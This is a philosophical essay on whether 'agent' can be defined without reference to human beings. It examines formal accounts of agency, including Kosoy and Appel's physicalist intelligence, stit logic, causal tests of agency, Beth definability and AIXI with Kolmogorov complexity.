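A strong chess program is good at something that almost nothing else is good at. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy and her co-author Alexander Appel build a measure on this thought in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2021). They call the quantity *g* "physicalist intelligence", and Kosoy's approach to agency grew out of it. In slightly simplified notation:

g(G | ξ; ζ, L) = −log Pr<sub>π∼ξ</sub>[ L<sub>pol</sub>(π, ζ) ≤ L<sub>pol</sub>(G\*, ζ) ]

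G is a program, and its policy, G\*, specifies what it would do after every possible history. L is a loss function, which assigns higher numbers to worse outcomes, and ζ is a set of beliefs about the world. L<sub>pol</sub> is a policy's expected loss under those beliefs. The quantity g is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability that a policy drawn at random from the baseline ξ does at least as well as G\*. If that probability is 1 in 1,024, g is 10 bits.

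A high g does not by itself show that G has the goal L, since one can make up a goal to fit any behaviour. Suppose something makes 20 patternless choices between left and right. If the "goal" is to make exactly those choices, only one policy in 2<sup>20</sup> does as well, and g is 20 bits. But it also takes about 20 bits to write this goal down. A natural correction is to subtract the length of the goal from g, which here leaves about zero. More is left when the goal is to win at chess, because the rules of chess are short to write down and random policies play terribly.

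If ξ gives all policies equal weight, something that always goes left again has a g of 20 bits, because "go left" is a short goal. But a simple rule describes the thing just as well as a goal does. Kosoy and Appel suggest that ξ should favour simple policies. The random draw then often produces "always left", so its g is low.

Kosoy later proposed the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023). It too relies on a measure of complexity, which in the idealised version does not account for running time. A reader objected that it would be odd if the measure worked only because of short programs that take an absurdly long time to halt. The reply was that the idealised version is only a toy model, and that a realistic one would have to take computation into account.

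To use g to find agents in the world, one also has to know which programs the world is running. Kosoy and Appel propose, roughly, that physics runs a program to the extent that the program's output affects the physical state. Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and a lamp is on with probability 0.6 if the output is 1 and 0.5 if it is 0. These probabilities differ by 0.1, so by their theory the program is running with a probability of at least 0.1. This works only for someone who does not already know the output. For someone certain that 2 + 2 is 4, every physical state fits only that answer, so the universe always counts as running "2 + 2". Which programs are running therefore seems to depend on what somebody knows.

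*Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* has trouble representing human beings as agents. The theory requires that the loss never go up when the universe runs more computations. A selfish agent must therefore count its own death as the worst possible outcome, and nobody could rationally think that a world is worse than no world at all, though people often do. When a reader asked how the theory could then represent human beings as agents, the reply began, "The short answer is, I don't know." Kosoy and Appel's favoured explanation is that people are imperfect reasoners of the kind the theory describes, but they also consider that the theory may be wrong. A theorist who took human beings as the standard of agency would probably not treat these two possibilities as equally open.

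### The thermostat in several frames

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that whether something is an agent depends on a frame of reference, much as a train passenger is at rest relative to the carriage but moving relative to the track. They use four conditions for agency, adapted from Barandiaran and colleagues, whose single norm condition they split into having a goal and adapting in light of that goal. A frame is a set of choices, one for each condition. Without these choices, they argue, nobody can say whether a thermostat is an agent.

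An agent needs a boundary. One could draw the thermostat's boundary around the box on the wall, include the heater, or leave out the temperature sensor. They borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which can be part of what the person acts and perceives with or just another object in the room. They admit that this condition may look different from the others, since moving the boundary arguably just changes which thing is being discussed.

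An agent must also be the source of its actions. A bird is the source of its wings' flapping, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball is not the source of its fall. According to Abel and colleagues, whether something is the source of its actions depends on which causes we include in our model. If a model of a thermostat contains only the temperature reading, the setting and the heater, the thermostat is the source of the action when it turns on the heat. If the model also contains the woman who chose the setting this morning, the thermostat may seem only to pass on her instruction.

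The argument is strongest for the condition that an agent must have a goal. A working thermostat seems to have the goal of keeping the room at 20°C. But a broken one whose output is always 20°C perfectly fits the goal "set the temperature to 20°C", and a rock fits the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Similarly, in machine learning, any attempt to infer a system's goal from its behaviour allows the answer that the system values every outcome equally and so has no reason to act differently. Some further principle, such as a preference for simple goals, has to separate the serious candidates from the silly ones.

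Finally, an agent adapts to what happens to it. The thermostat's output changes when the room gets cold, but the rule connecting temperature to output stays the same. The thermostat therefore adapts only if adaptation doesn't require a change in the rule.

Because agency on this account means meeting the four conditions, Abel and colleagues conclude that it depends on the frame too. They call the argument purely philosophical and say they have given neither an exact definition of a frame nor a formal proof. Physicists can calculate the passenger's speed in one frame from his speed in another, but nobody has yet given a rule of this kind for agency.

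They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, but their examples show only that several boundaries are possible, not that all are equally good. A boundary around the left half of the thermostat and a nearby teacup would be useless for predicting anything. Barandiaran and colleagues would add that an agent has to supply its own boundary and norm, so the thermostat isn't an agent whichever frame we choose, though their definition also leaves some choices to the modeller.

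### Agency as a social relation

For Abel and colleagues, a frame can be any set of choices. In *Agents without Agency*, a paper from the 2025 conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, Timaite and Castelle replace the frame with society. They hold that agency is a status that arises when people treat each other, or a machine, as answerable for what happens, rather than a property that an individual has to any degree. They therefore want researchers to ask how people come to treat something as an agent, and they reject the question of what agency really is.

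Timaite and Castelle draw their evidence partly from anthropology. Some languages mark the doer of an action in their grammar. In Samoan, for example, the word for a boy who throws a rock may take a different ending or particle from the word for a boy who falls. Anthropologists can therefore observe whom speakers of these languages treat as an agent, and in what situations. Timaite and Castelle also cite an experiment in which some participants came to regard a chatbot as an agent and others did not.

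They then examine six definitions that AI researchers gave in the 1990s. Following the anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman, they divide agency into flexibility and accountability. Flexibility is the ability to control one's behaviour, design it for a purpose and anticipate how others will react. Accountability means that others may praise or blame the behaviour, and may grant a right or impose a duty to engage in it. All six definitions include control and design, but only Cristiano Castelfranchi's includes anticipation or any part of accountability. In his account, an agent that benefits from another's action may owe a favour in return.

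This might show that the definitions leave out something essential, or only that they are about a different subject. Nobody holds an ant to account for dropping its crumb, but dropping the crumb and having it blown away are different events, and would be even on an island with no people. Being answerable to others belongs more naturally to persons. Timaite and Castelle could reply that the ant is an agent only in a thinner sense, which doesn't interest them, but then they have not shown that agency in the thinner sense is relational.

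The account also makes it hard to say that a community has made a mistake about agency. If sailors blame the sea for a shipwreck, they treat it as answerable, yet it did not act. Timaite and Castelle themselves warn that companies may call their AI models agents to shift blame to the models. For this to be an error and not just a new custom, something about the models or the companies must make it wrong. Timaite and Castelle can cite the social fact that people built the system and profit from it, without citing anything inside the model. But this reply better explains why the blame is misplaced than whether the model acted.

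### Who does the describing

If what counts as an agent depends on who describes it, and the describers are human, then human beings seem to be basic after all. On this new kind of human-first view, the ant would be an agent because of how human beings predict its behavior, whether or not the ant resembles them.

Most of these accounts don't require the describer to be human. Orseau and colleagues specify a "mechanical observer", and their formula gives the same result whether a person or a computer evaluates it. Dennett's Martians could take the intentional stance toward each other. Timaite and Castelle are the exception, since they ask what human societies do, but even they don't treat "human being" as a fixed starting point. They criticise philosophers for taking the category for granted, and cite the sociologist Monica Casper, who argues that decisions about who has agency help determine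 who counts as human.

Even if the describer is not human, there must still be a describer. The person who began the LessWrong discussion asks who an agent is an abstraction for, if it is just a convenient way of grouping the facts. A hammer is also an abstraction, but the person who recognises it is not part of it, whereas whoever defines an agent is also an agent.

One of the answers, which relies on Kosoy and Appel's theory, accepts this. It treats the "viewpoint agent", the one who forms hypotheses, draws inferences and decides, as fundamental. On this view, all other agents are programs with a high g that the universe is running, and they are no more fundamental than rocks. But the claim that the universe runs them is one of the viewpoint agent's beliefs, so the account does not eliminate agency completely.

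On this answer, agents are basic, at least in explanation, and human beings are not, because a Martian or a machine could have the viewpoint. Dennett says something similar in "True Believers". You can take the physical stance to predict what anyone will do, including yourself, but you cannot give up the intentional stance toward yourself while you do it, because you predict for a reason and on the basis of what you believe.

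This leaves us without a definition of "agent" in other terms, because the definition includes the viewpoint agent. The viewpoint agent is also unusual, because it has to be able to form hypotheses. Another participant in the discussion remarks that insects are agents although they presumably have no use for definitions. An ant can't work out which programs the universe is running. An account of this kind therefore explains the ant's agency in terms of a much more sophisticated kind of agency.

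We may be able to define agency without a describer. Speed is relative to a frame of reference, but a road can serve as that frame even if nobody is watching. Likewise, the formula in *Agents and Devices* requires a list of rules, a list of goals and a weight for each, and the probability follows by arithmetic even if no one has ever held those beliefs. On this reading, "agent" is short for "agent relative to such-and-such weights", and its definition refers to neither human beings nor agents. A defender of the viewpoint agent will say that we should care about some weights more than others because they are *ours*. That is a good reason to be interested in them, but it doesn't make us part of the definition.

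"Poisonous" works similarly. Chocolate is poisonous to dogs, but when we call a mushroom poisonous without saying to whom, we mean to human beings. Human beings are the default, even though "poisonous to x" does not mention them. If "agent" has a similar default, then our memory, our speed of calculation and the goals that occur to us help to determine what we ordinarily call an agent, and a human-first theorist is right about that much. How much the default matters depends on how much other observers would disagree with us. Kosoy and Appel offer a tentative reason to expect agreement. When an agent learns a hypothesis, its having done so becomes a fact about the physical world, and another agent that knows the first is rational has to take that fact into account. They conclude only that there is "possibly" a sense in which the facts about which computations the world runs are objective.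 Orseau and colleagues thought it would be informative to compare their formula's results with human judgments, but their experiments did not do so.

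## Whether either concept can be defined from the other in a formal language

In English it is hard to tell whether a definition of "agent" relies on the concept of a human being, because we explain every word using other words. This is easier to check in a formal language, which has a fixed list of symbols, rules for combining them into sentences and rules for drawing conclusions. First-order logic, the standard example, has symbols for "not", "and", "if", "every" and "some", and a theorist adds predicates such as Human(x) and Agent(x). A theory is a set of sentences called axioms. A model of the theory consists of a collection of things and a specification of which things each predicate applies to, under which all the axioms are true.

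An explicit definition of a predicate P has the form "for every x, P(x) if and only if φ(x)", where φ(x) uses only the other symbols. The encyclopedia entry *Beth’s theorem and Craig’s theorem* contrasts this with implicit definition. A theory defines P implicitly if its axioms leave only one option for P once we fix what the other symbols apply to. Suppose a theory of whole numbers has the axiom that every number is even or odd but not both. Fixing the even numbers also fixes the odd ones, and the explicit definition "x is odd if and only if x is not even" follows from the axiom.

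In 1900 the Italian logician Alessandro Padoa described a way to show that a term T cannot be defined from the other terms of a theory. You look for two models of the theory that contain the same things and agree on every other term, but differ on T. A definition of T would use only the terms on which the models agree, so it would pick out the same things in both models, which T does not.

nLab's *Beth definability theorem* calls this probably the oldest result in model theory, the study of how sentences relate to the models that make them true. The Dutch logician Evert Willem Beth proved the converse for first-order theories in 1953. If no explicit definition follows from the theory, then a pair of models of Padoa's kind always exists. The article *Beth definability* adds that the theorem fails if we consider only finite models, so someone who compares finite models and finds no disagreement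 has not yet shown that there is a definition. One pair that disagrees is enough to rule a definition out, however small the models are.

### Ana, an ant and a stone

If a theory's only axiom is that all humans are agents, Padoa's method can show that neither concept is definable from the other in that theory. Three models are enough, each of a world that contains only a woman called Ana, an ant and a stone.

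| Model | Human applies to | Agent applies to |
|---|---|---|
| A | Ana | Ana and the ant |
| B | Ana and the ant | Ana and the ant |
| C | Ana | Ana |

The axiom is true in all three models. Models A and B have the same agents but different humans, so "human" is not definable from "agent". Nor is "agent" definable from "human", because models A and C have the same humans but different agents.

In Model B, the ant is human. Nobody believes this, but the axiom allows it. To rule it out, we have to add another known fact about ants or people, and whether either term then becomes definable depends on which fact we add.

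Suppose we add the predicate Rational(x) and the axiom that something is human if and only if it is a rational agent. This makes "human" definable from "agent" and "rational". "Agent" is still not definable from the other two, because if Ana is the only human and the only rational thing, the axioms hold whether or not an ant is an agent. A human-first theorist would instead add the relation Resembles(x, y) and the axiom that something is an agent if and only if it resembles some human being in the relevant way. "Agent" is then definable from "human" and "resembles". If everything resembles itself in this way, it follows that all humans are agents, so we no longer need that as an axiom.

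There is no logical reason to prefer either addition. Each theorist gets their preferred definition by adopting an axiom that the other would reject. The two concepts can also be definable from each other. This happens if we add the axiom that all agents are human, because the two predicates then apply to the same things in every model.

The original axiom is open to dispute because of the patient in the coma and perhaps the newborn. The weaker claim that human beings belong to a species whose healthy adults act would take more vocabulary to state. The result does not depend on the axiom, however. If we drop it, models A, B and C are still models of what remains, so neither term becomes definable. The result is rather weak, since the same test would show that neither "red" nor "round" can be defined from the other. It shows that one contested sentence is too little to define either term,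 which neither side had denied. Theories with more content are a better test of whether anyone can define agents without mentioning human beings.

### Objects with goals

Computer scientists have sometimes defined agents by comparison with people. Luck and d'Inverno, in *A Conceptual Framework for Agent Definition and Development*, cite one definition on which agents are programs that do for you what another person could do, and another on which they behave like travel agents or insurance agents. Luck and d'Inverno's own definition mentions no people. They write it in Z, a language for specifying software that extends first-order logic and set theory, and build it up in four levels:

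- An *entity* is a non-empty set of attributes, such as being red or heavy.
- An *object* is an entity with a non-empty set of capabilities, which are actions that can change its environment.
- An *agent* is an object with a non-empty set of goals, where a goal is a state of affairs to bring about.
- An *autonomous agent* is an agent with a non-empty set of motivations, such as hunger or greed.

Their examples are a teacup and a robot that fits tyres to cars. The robot can lift and carry things. Its goals are to fit tyres and charge its battery, and its motivations include something like hunger, which makes it recharge when its power is low. The cup has no motivations, but while it holds somebody's tea it has the goal of storing tea, so it is an agent. If its owner turns it over and uses it as a paperweight, it is an agent with a different goal. If it sits on a table serving no purpose, it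 is just an object.

Padoa's method shows that "agent" cannot be defined from attributes and capabilities alone. The cup may have the same attributes and capabilities while it stores tea for a customer and after the customer has finished with it, but it is an agent only while it stores the tea, because it then has a goal. The cup does not have to represent this goal, since Luck and d'Inverno allow us to ascribe one to it. In their example, a waiter who sees a half-full cup in a café treats it as an agent storing tea unless he thinks the customer has finished, in which case he treats it as an object to clear away.

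The cup gets its goal from the customer, so to apply the definition to the cup we must already know that something else has a purpose. If every agent borrowed its goals from another, the borrowing would never end. Luck and d'Inverno stop it with autonomous agents, which generate goals from their own motivations. They describe a motivation as a desire or preference that can lead to goals, but in Z motivations are a "given set", a type whose members the specification does not describe. This part of the theory does not mention human beings, but it leaves undefined what it is for Ana, or an ant, to want something.

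### Seeing to it

Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff leave "agent" undefined. Their logic adds one construction to ordinary sentences, "a sees to it that Q", written [a stit: Q], where Q can be any sentence. Using an example from *Moby-Dick*, the thesis *Independent agents in branching time* paraphrases "Ishmael sails on board the Pequod" as "Ishmael sees to it that Ishmael sails on board the Pequod". Belnap (1991), in *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency*, uses such paraphrases to test for agency. "Ana shut the gate" passes because it means much the same as "Ana saw to it that she shut the gate", but "Ana caught a cold" normally fails.

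Belnap traces the idea to Anselm of Canterbury, who around 1100 analysed doing as making it so that something is or is not the case. Belnap prefers this to Davidson's treatment of actions as events, partly because sentences, unlike events, have negations. We can say that Ana refrained from shutting the gate, or that someone ordered her to shut it, and a logic of action should explain how these sentences depend on the shorter one they contain.

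The models represent time as a tree of moments, in which each moment has one past and many possible futures. A history is a complete path through the tree. At every moment, each agent has a choice set, which divides the histories through that moment into groups. The agent chooses a group, and the rest of the world determines which history in that group comes about. An agent cannot choose between two histories that separate only later. Whichever groups the agents choose at a moment, at least one history must belong to all of them.

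[a stit: Q] is then true at a moment m if and only if there was an earlier moment w such that:

1. Q is true at every moment that is simultaneous with m and that a's choice at w left open; and
2. Q is not true at some moment that is simultaneous with m and that was still possible at w.

Suppose that at noon Ana can either push the gate or walk on. If she pushes it, it will be shut at ten past twelve, whether or not it rains. If she walks on, the wind may or may not blow it shut. By pushing the gate, Ana sees to it that it is shut, because her choice guarantees this and it might otherwise have stayed open. If she walks on and the wind shuts it, she has not seen to it that the gate is shut, because her choice did not guarantee this. Nobody sees to it that two and two make four, because that is true at every possible moment.

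The clause does not mention intention. Belnap and Perloff acknowledge in *In the realm of agents* that their method does not freely treat actions as things or refer to intentions. Davidson's man who empties his cup of coffee, thinking it is tea, therefore sees to it that coffee spills, provided that his choice guaranteed the spill.

Belnap says that agents and their choices have to be added to branching time because "one cannot get something for nothing". Padoa's method supports him, since two models can share the same tree of moments and the same facts about gates and crumbs but differ in who makes choices. Only Ana does in one model, while both Ana and the ant do in the other. "Agent" therefore cannot be defined from branching time and ordinary facts.

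The theory can keep the axiom that all humans are agents, because it allows an agent to have a choice set with only one option. Belnap says this certainly describes us when we are asleep, and we could likewise treat a patient in a coma as an agent with one option at each moment. But the clause also lets us add a stone to the list of agents and give it one option at every moment. Being an agent would then mean very little, since a stone would qualify without ever seeing to anything. Its "choice" would leave open everything that was already possible, so the two conditions could not both hold.

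Someone who agrees with Steward that agents must have two-way powers could add an axiom that every agent has more than one option at some moment. This would exclude the stone and anyone who never has a choice. We would still need to know which things have options, which the theory takes as given. Belnap evidently had a narrower notion in mind than his clause requires, since he sets aside research on computer programs because it concerns "action" in a wide sense that includes the action of starter motors.

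### A mouse on the ice

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) offers a definition that an experimenter can test: an agent is a system that would change its policy (its rule for what to do in each situation) if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would probably change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

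In the main example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares and can go left or right. The squares are icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability p, initially 0.75, and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability q, initially 0.9, and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), which is initially 0.70. The table shows what happens when an experimenter changes the ice, the location of the cheese, or both.

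| p | q | Chance of cheese if it chooses right | Chance if it chooses left | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.70 | 0.30 | Right |

Kenton and colleagues represent this with a causal graph, in which arrows show what affects what. The mouse's choice affects its position, and its position affects whether it gets the cheese. To each of these variables they add a "mechanism", which determines how that variable depends on the ones before it. The number p belongs to the mechanism for position, q belongs to the mechanism for getting the cheese, and the mouse's policy is the mechanism for its choice. The test then has three steps:

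1. Change one mechanism while holding the others fixed, and see whether the policy responds. The mouse's policy responds to both the ice and the location of the cheese.
2. Break the connection between the changed variable and whatever it affects, and see whether the policy still responds. If the mouse's position no longer makes any difference to its getting the cheese, it stops responding to changes in the ice, so it cared about its position only as a means. In this model the cheese affects nothing further, so there is no connection to break, and the mouse still responds to where the cheese is.
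3. Break the connection between the choice and its effects. If the policy now stops responding, it was responding for the sake of those effects. The mouse's policy does stop, because its choice no longer affects where it goes.

A variable whose mechanism passes these tests is a decision, and the variable it responds to for its own sake is what the agent values. The experimenter has to make the mouse aware of each change. Kenton and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment many times under the new conditions so that the mouse can learn from earlier rounds, in which case the definition may not need a mental notion.

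By this test an ordinary thermostat is not an agent, because if somebody changed the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. They consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from such a process. Similarly, an insect with a fixed routine may fail the test by itself but pass it together with the natural selection that produced the routine. It is odd, though, to call the insect and natural selection together an agent.

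The answer also depends on the variables in the model. If the experimenter leaves the cheese out of the model, the test treats position as what the mouse values. In another example, a human being and a robot share a single goal, and the procedure wrongly assigns all their decisions to one agent.

Kenton and colleagues prove that under five assumptions their procedure identifies every decision and every goal correctly. The proof starts with a model that already specifies which variables are decisions and which are goals, hides these labels and shows that the experiments recover them. It also assumes that every agent does as well as it possibly can, by its own goals, in every situation, which real people do not. Under weaker assumptions, the procedure can still find decisions, but it may also report some that are not there. The theorem therefore shows that the procedure finds agents of the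 kind that game theorists describe, but it does not settle whether "agent" means that kind of thing.

### What a formal definition proves

*Discovering Agents* refutes the claim that conditions for agency can't be stated without mentioning human beings. That claim is easy to refute, because even a bad definition can do it. "An agent is anything heavier than a kilogram" doesn't mention human beings, and we reject it because it has nothing to do with what we mean by "agent". A human-first theorist can say the same about more sophisticated definitions. Luck and d'Inverno, for example, base theirs partly on the dictionary sense of "agent" as one who acts for another, which is why a teacup can qualify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that definitions serve various functions. A commission defines a border between two countries by deciding where it will run, whereas a chemist discovers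 a definition. Luck and d'Inverno are closer to the commission, since they aim to organise a field in which people were using one word in many ways.

A definition can also leave out the word "human" and still depend on human beings. One example is the earlier definition of an agent as whatever resembles some human being. If a biologist can define human beings by descent and anatomy, we can substitute her definition for the word "human". Two models that match in descent, anatomy and resemblance will then match in which things are agents, so by Padoa's test "agent" no longer depends on "human". But human beings are still the standard, so an ant would not be an agent in a world without them. A more informative test is whether facts about human beings affect which other things are agents. On Kenton and colleagues' definition they don't, because whether a mouse changes course when the cheese moves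 does not depend on what people are like.

People help us check the definition. Kenton and colleagues remark that, before we have a theory, human beings may be the most prototypical agents, and they note that their method reliably counts humans as agents. If it had not, that would have been a serious objection. The human-first theorist is right to that extent, but using an example to check a definition does not make it part of the definition. In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing arrived at his definition of a computable number by thinking about a person working with pencil and paper. The machines in his definition have a tape and a table of instructions, and we can understand how these machines work without knowing anything about people.

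Defenders of formal definitions can add that we should judge a definition by what follows from it. The web page *Agent* describes agents as having a boundary, inputs and outputs, a model of the world, values and a way to choose actions. It says that theorems deriving this structure from other conditions would be a significant further reason to use the concept. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) gives an example of this kind of result. It describes a procedure that infers how the world works from an ideal agent's choices. The procedure presents the agent with mixtures of two situations and finds the mixture at which its decision changes.

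A variation on the mouse's problem shows why this works. Suppose the mouse can take a crumb worth half a piece of cheese or run across the ice for a whole piece. If the way is open, it reaches the cheese with probability p; if the way is blocked, it never does. If the way is open with probability r, running is worth rp pieces of cheese on average, so an ideal mouse runs when rp is greater than 1/2. If it starts to run once r passes 2/3, then p must be 3/4. An observer who knows the payoffs can therefore learn how slippery the ice is by watching what the mouse chooses. The same reasoning applies to a mouse, a person or a program, which is some reason to treat them as one kind of thing.

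Theorems can also reveal a gap between the formal notion and the ordinary one. Suppose Ana tells her son to shut the gate, and he later does. We might say that she saw to it that he shut it, but in stit logic she did not. If he saw to it himself, the gate could still have stayed open when he chose. Ana could not choose between futures that separated only at that point, so her choice did not guarantee that he would shut it. A critic will say that the logic defines something other than what we ordinarily mean by seeing to it. A defender will answer that the theorem brings out something we already believed, since if Ana had made sure of the result, shutting the gate would not have been up to him. I find the defender's answer plausible, but because of how we understand people who make choices, and the theorem cannot supply that understanding.

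Agreement among independent definitions would be better evidence. Logicians came to trust Turing's definition of computability partly because very different definitions turned out to cover the same functions. Definitions of agency have not converged in this way. When Ana props a door open with the stone, the stone becomes an agent for Luck and d'Inverno, because it serves her purpose. For Kenton and colleagues, it is not an agent, because it would not adapt to a heavier door. In stit logic, it is an agent only if we include it in the list of agents.

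## Whether the shortest description settles which concept comes first

Formal definitions of agency disagree about which things are agents, so it would help to have a way of comparing the two concepts that did not rely on anyone's favourite definition. Length might offer one. Scientists generally prefer the shortest theory that fits the facts, and we can ask in the same spirit which of two concepts has the shorter description. An agent-first theorist can then argue as follows:

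1. An ideal agent fits in a single equation.
2. A human being takes a whole genome to describe, and a history as well.
3. So "agent" has a much shorter description than "human being".
4. Of two concepts, the one with the shorter description is more basic.
5. So "agent" is more basic than "human being".

The best support for the opening premise comes from computer science. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Marcus Hutter (2012) expects any model of human intelligence to be messy. But he thinks that ideal rational behaviour captures the essence of intelligence, and that mathematicians can formalise it completely. He calls his ideal agent AIXI and can define it in one line. Something intricate can have a simple source, as when the short rule z → z² + c generates endlessly detailed pictures.

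### One equation and three billion letters

The easiest route to AIXI is through a measure of intelligence that Hutter and Shane Legg proposed in *Universal Intelligence* (2007):

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub>(π)

Here π is an agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action after any history. An environment, μ, responds to actions with observations and rewards, and V<sub>μ</sub>(π) is the total reward the agent can expect from it. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps the coins if she is right. The player is the agent, the coins are the environment, and with fair coins she does best by always guessing one. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.

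K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of the environment, so each extra bit in its shortest description halves its weight. Simpler environments get more weight because intelligent people expect simple patterns. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 to come next, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 produces the same four numbers and then 58.

Suppose there are only two environments, one with a 3-bit description and one with a 10-bit description. Agent A earns 0.9 in the simple environment and 0.1 in the complicated one, and agent B does the reverse. A scores 0.9/8 + 0.1/1,024, or about 0.113, and B scores about 0.013. AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score over all environments. A full description would also have to explain the symbols, but that would presumably take at most a few thousand bits.

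The human genome has about 3.1 billion letters. Each is one of four possible letters, so it takes two bits, for a total of 6.2 billion bits, or about 775 megabytes. The genome contains many repeats, so this is an upper limit on the information it contributes. If only a tenth of it is functional, as some geneticists estimate, about 600 million bits remain. But the figure leaves out everything else a genome needs to become a person, including an egg cell that can express it, a womb, and years of food, conversation and upbringing.

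The large gap in length between the equation and the genome doesn't settle the question, because they don't describe the two concepts. The genome describes the inherited part of one human being, and the equation describes one perfect agent. We need a program that sorts agents from everything else and another that does the same for human beings, but the equation doesn't sort anything. *Universal Intelligence* places no limits on what an agent can be, and gives as examples an algorithm that prints the digits of √e and a human being who pushes buttons on a keyboard. A stone that always "chose" the same action would also be an agent, with a low score. The formula measures how intelligent something is once we have assumed that it is an agent. Hutter prefers a measure to a yes-or-no definition of intelligence because he thinks any threshold would be arbitrary.

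AIXI also has no description length in the strict sense, because no program can compute what it would do. The defender can substitute Hutter's restricted version, AIXItl, which considers only programs up to a fixed length and running time. AIXItl is computable and still has a short description, although it would run extremely slowly.

Another difficulty is that AIXI is not part of the world it acts on. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls such agents "dualistic" because they are outside their environment and interact with it only through fixed channels. Anyone using the equation must decide beforehand where the agent ends and its environment begins. An ant has no labelled channels for actions and rewards, and telling the ant apart from the leaves and soil is much of what a definition of "agent" should help us do.

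A human-first theorist may also point out that *Universal Intelligence* takes its informal definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, from what psychologists have said about human intelligence. This explains how Legg and Hutter found the formula, but the formula itself does not refer to human beings.

### The demand for a working detector

In a 2015 discussion on LessWrong, participants argued about this gap between having a formula and being able to find agents. They began by asking whether God would be a simple explanation of the universe, then whether "agent" is a simple concept. One participant was sure it is. He argued that you could easily pick out the agents on an alien planet, and that agents are in any case just the things that can take part in game-like interactions. A critic replied that he could pick them out only because his brain contains complicated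 machinery for doing so. Nobody knows how to program a computer to recognise game-like interactions either, especially without already knowing which things are agents.

The defender then argued that a short agent detector must exist, even if nobody can write it:

1. The laws of physics are short, so a short program can simulate a universe.
2. If the simulation runs for long enough, a superintelligent AI will probably arise and take over that universe.
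3. To succeed, the AI must be good at detecting agents.
4. So a short program can detect agents, by running the simulation and asking the AI.

Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time, so it doesn't matter that the simulation would take unimaginably long. The critics replied that the program also has to locate the AI inside the simulated universe, put a question to it in a form it can use, and interpret the answer. Each step adds bits to the program, and nobody had shown that the number is small. The defender proposed writing the question into the simulation in the AI's own language. One critic granted that something like this might work in principle, but saw no reason to expect an AI alone in its universe to have a language or to answer. Another participant asked for a precise computational definition of an agent detector and evidence that it handles every conceivable edge case.

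The critic's best point was that the argument would work for any concept. A superintelligent AI should be good at recognising many kinds of patterns, including human beings. If asking the AI gives us a short description of how to detect agents, it gives us an equally short description of how to detect human beings, so the descriptions of the two concepts are about the same length.

It is fair to demand a working detector, but failing to build one would not prove that "agent" is complex. No general procedure can establish that a given program is the shortest one for its task, so a detector would only set an upper limit on the length of the concept's shortest description. Orseau and colleagues' formula for comparing agents with devices is short, and so is Kenton and colleagues' test of whether a policy responds to changed circumstances. But somebody has to pick out the system and the relevant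 variables before applying either, and that step may require the longest description.

A program that detects human beings might be shorter than the genome suggests. If some stretch of 50 letters occurs in the DNA of every human being and nowhere else, the program can store it in 100 bits. It would also need instructions for reading DNA and a way to distinguish a whole organism from a drop of its blood. Still, the second premise of the argument gives the amount of information needed to build a human being, and a program doesn't have to be able to build one in order to recognise one.

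### Languages in which "human" is short

In English, "agent" and "human" have five letters each. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky explained in his essay "Occam's Razor" (2007) why such counts mislead people. "A witch did it" is a short explanation of anything. A program that simulates Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism is far shorter than one that simulates an angry, thinking god, even though it is quicker to tell someone that Thor throws the lightning than to teach them the equations. Thor seems simple because the listener's brain already contains what it takes to understand anger, so the speaker doesn't have to describe anger.

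The word "human" is short for the same reason. But Yudkowsky's example does not support putting the agent first, because Thor is also an agent, and the complexity that people overlook in him includes that of intelligence. The essay gives a reason to count the bits in programs instead of words, but it does not give the count.

Programs also come in different languages, and this is where the *invariance theorem* applies. For any two general-purpose programming languages A and B, there is a constant c such that, for every x,

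K<sub>A</sub>(x) ≤ K<sub>B</sub>(x) + c

This is because we can turn the shortest program for x in language B into a program for x in language A by putting an interpreter in front of it, which is a program in A that runs programs written in B. The constant c is the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every x. A few thousand extra bits hardly matter for very long strings, but when we compare just two concepts, c may be larger than the difference between the lengths of their shortest descriptions.

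Suppose, for illustration, that in language A the shortest description of "agent" takes 2,000 bits and the shortest description of "human being" takes 1,000,000. Language B has two rules. If a program starts with 0, the computer runs the rest of it as a program in A. If the program consists of the single digit 1, the computer prints the description of "human being". In B, "agent" takes 2,001 bits and "human being" takes 1, which reverses the order. The theorem still holds, because an interpreter for B written in A has to contain the million-bit description.

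The defender will say that language B is rigged, and the theorem helps make this complaint precise. The order can reverse only if the two interpreters, from A to B and from B to A, are together at least as long as the original gap of 998,000 bits. If each interpreter takes 10,000 bits, "human being" remains longer in language B by at least 978,000 bits. So if the gap is that large, no ordinary change of language will reverse the order. But if a human detector takes only 3,000 bits, the order could differ between two ordinary languages.

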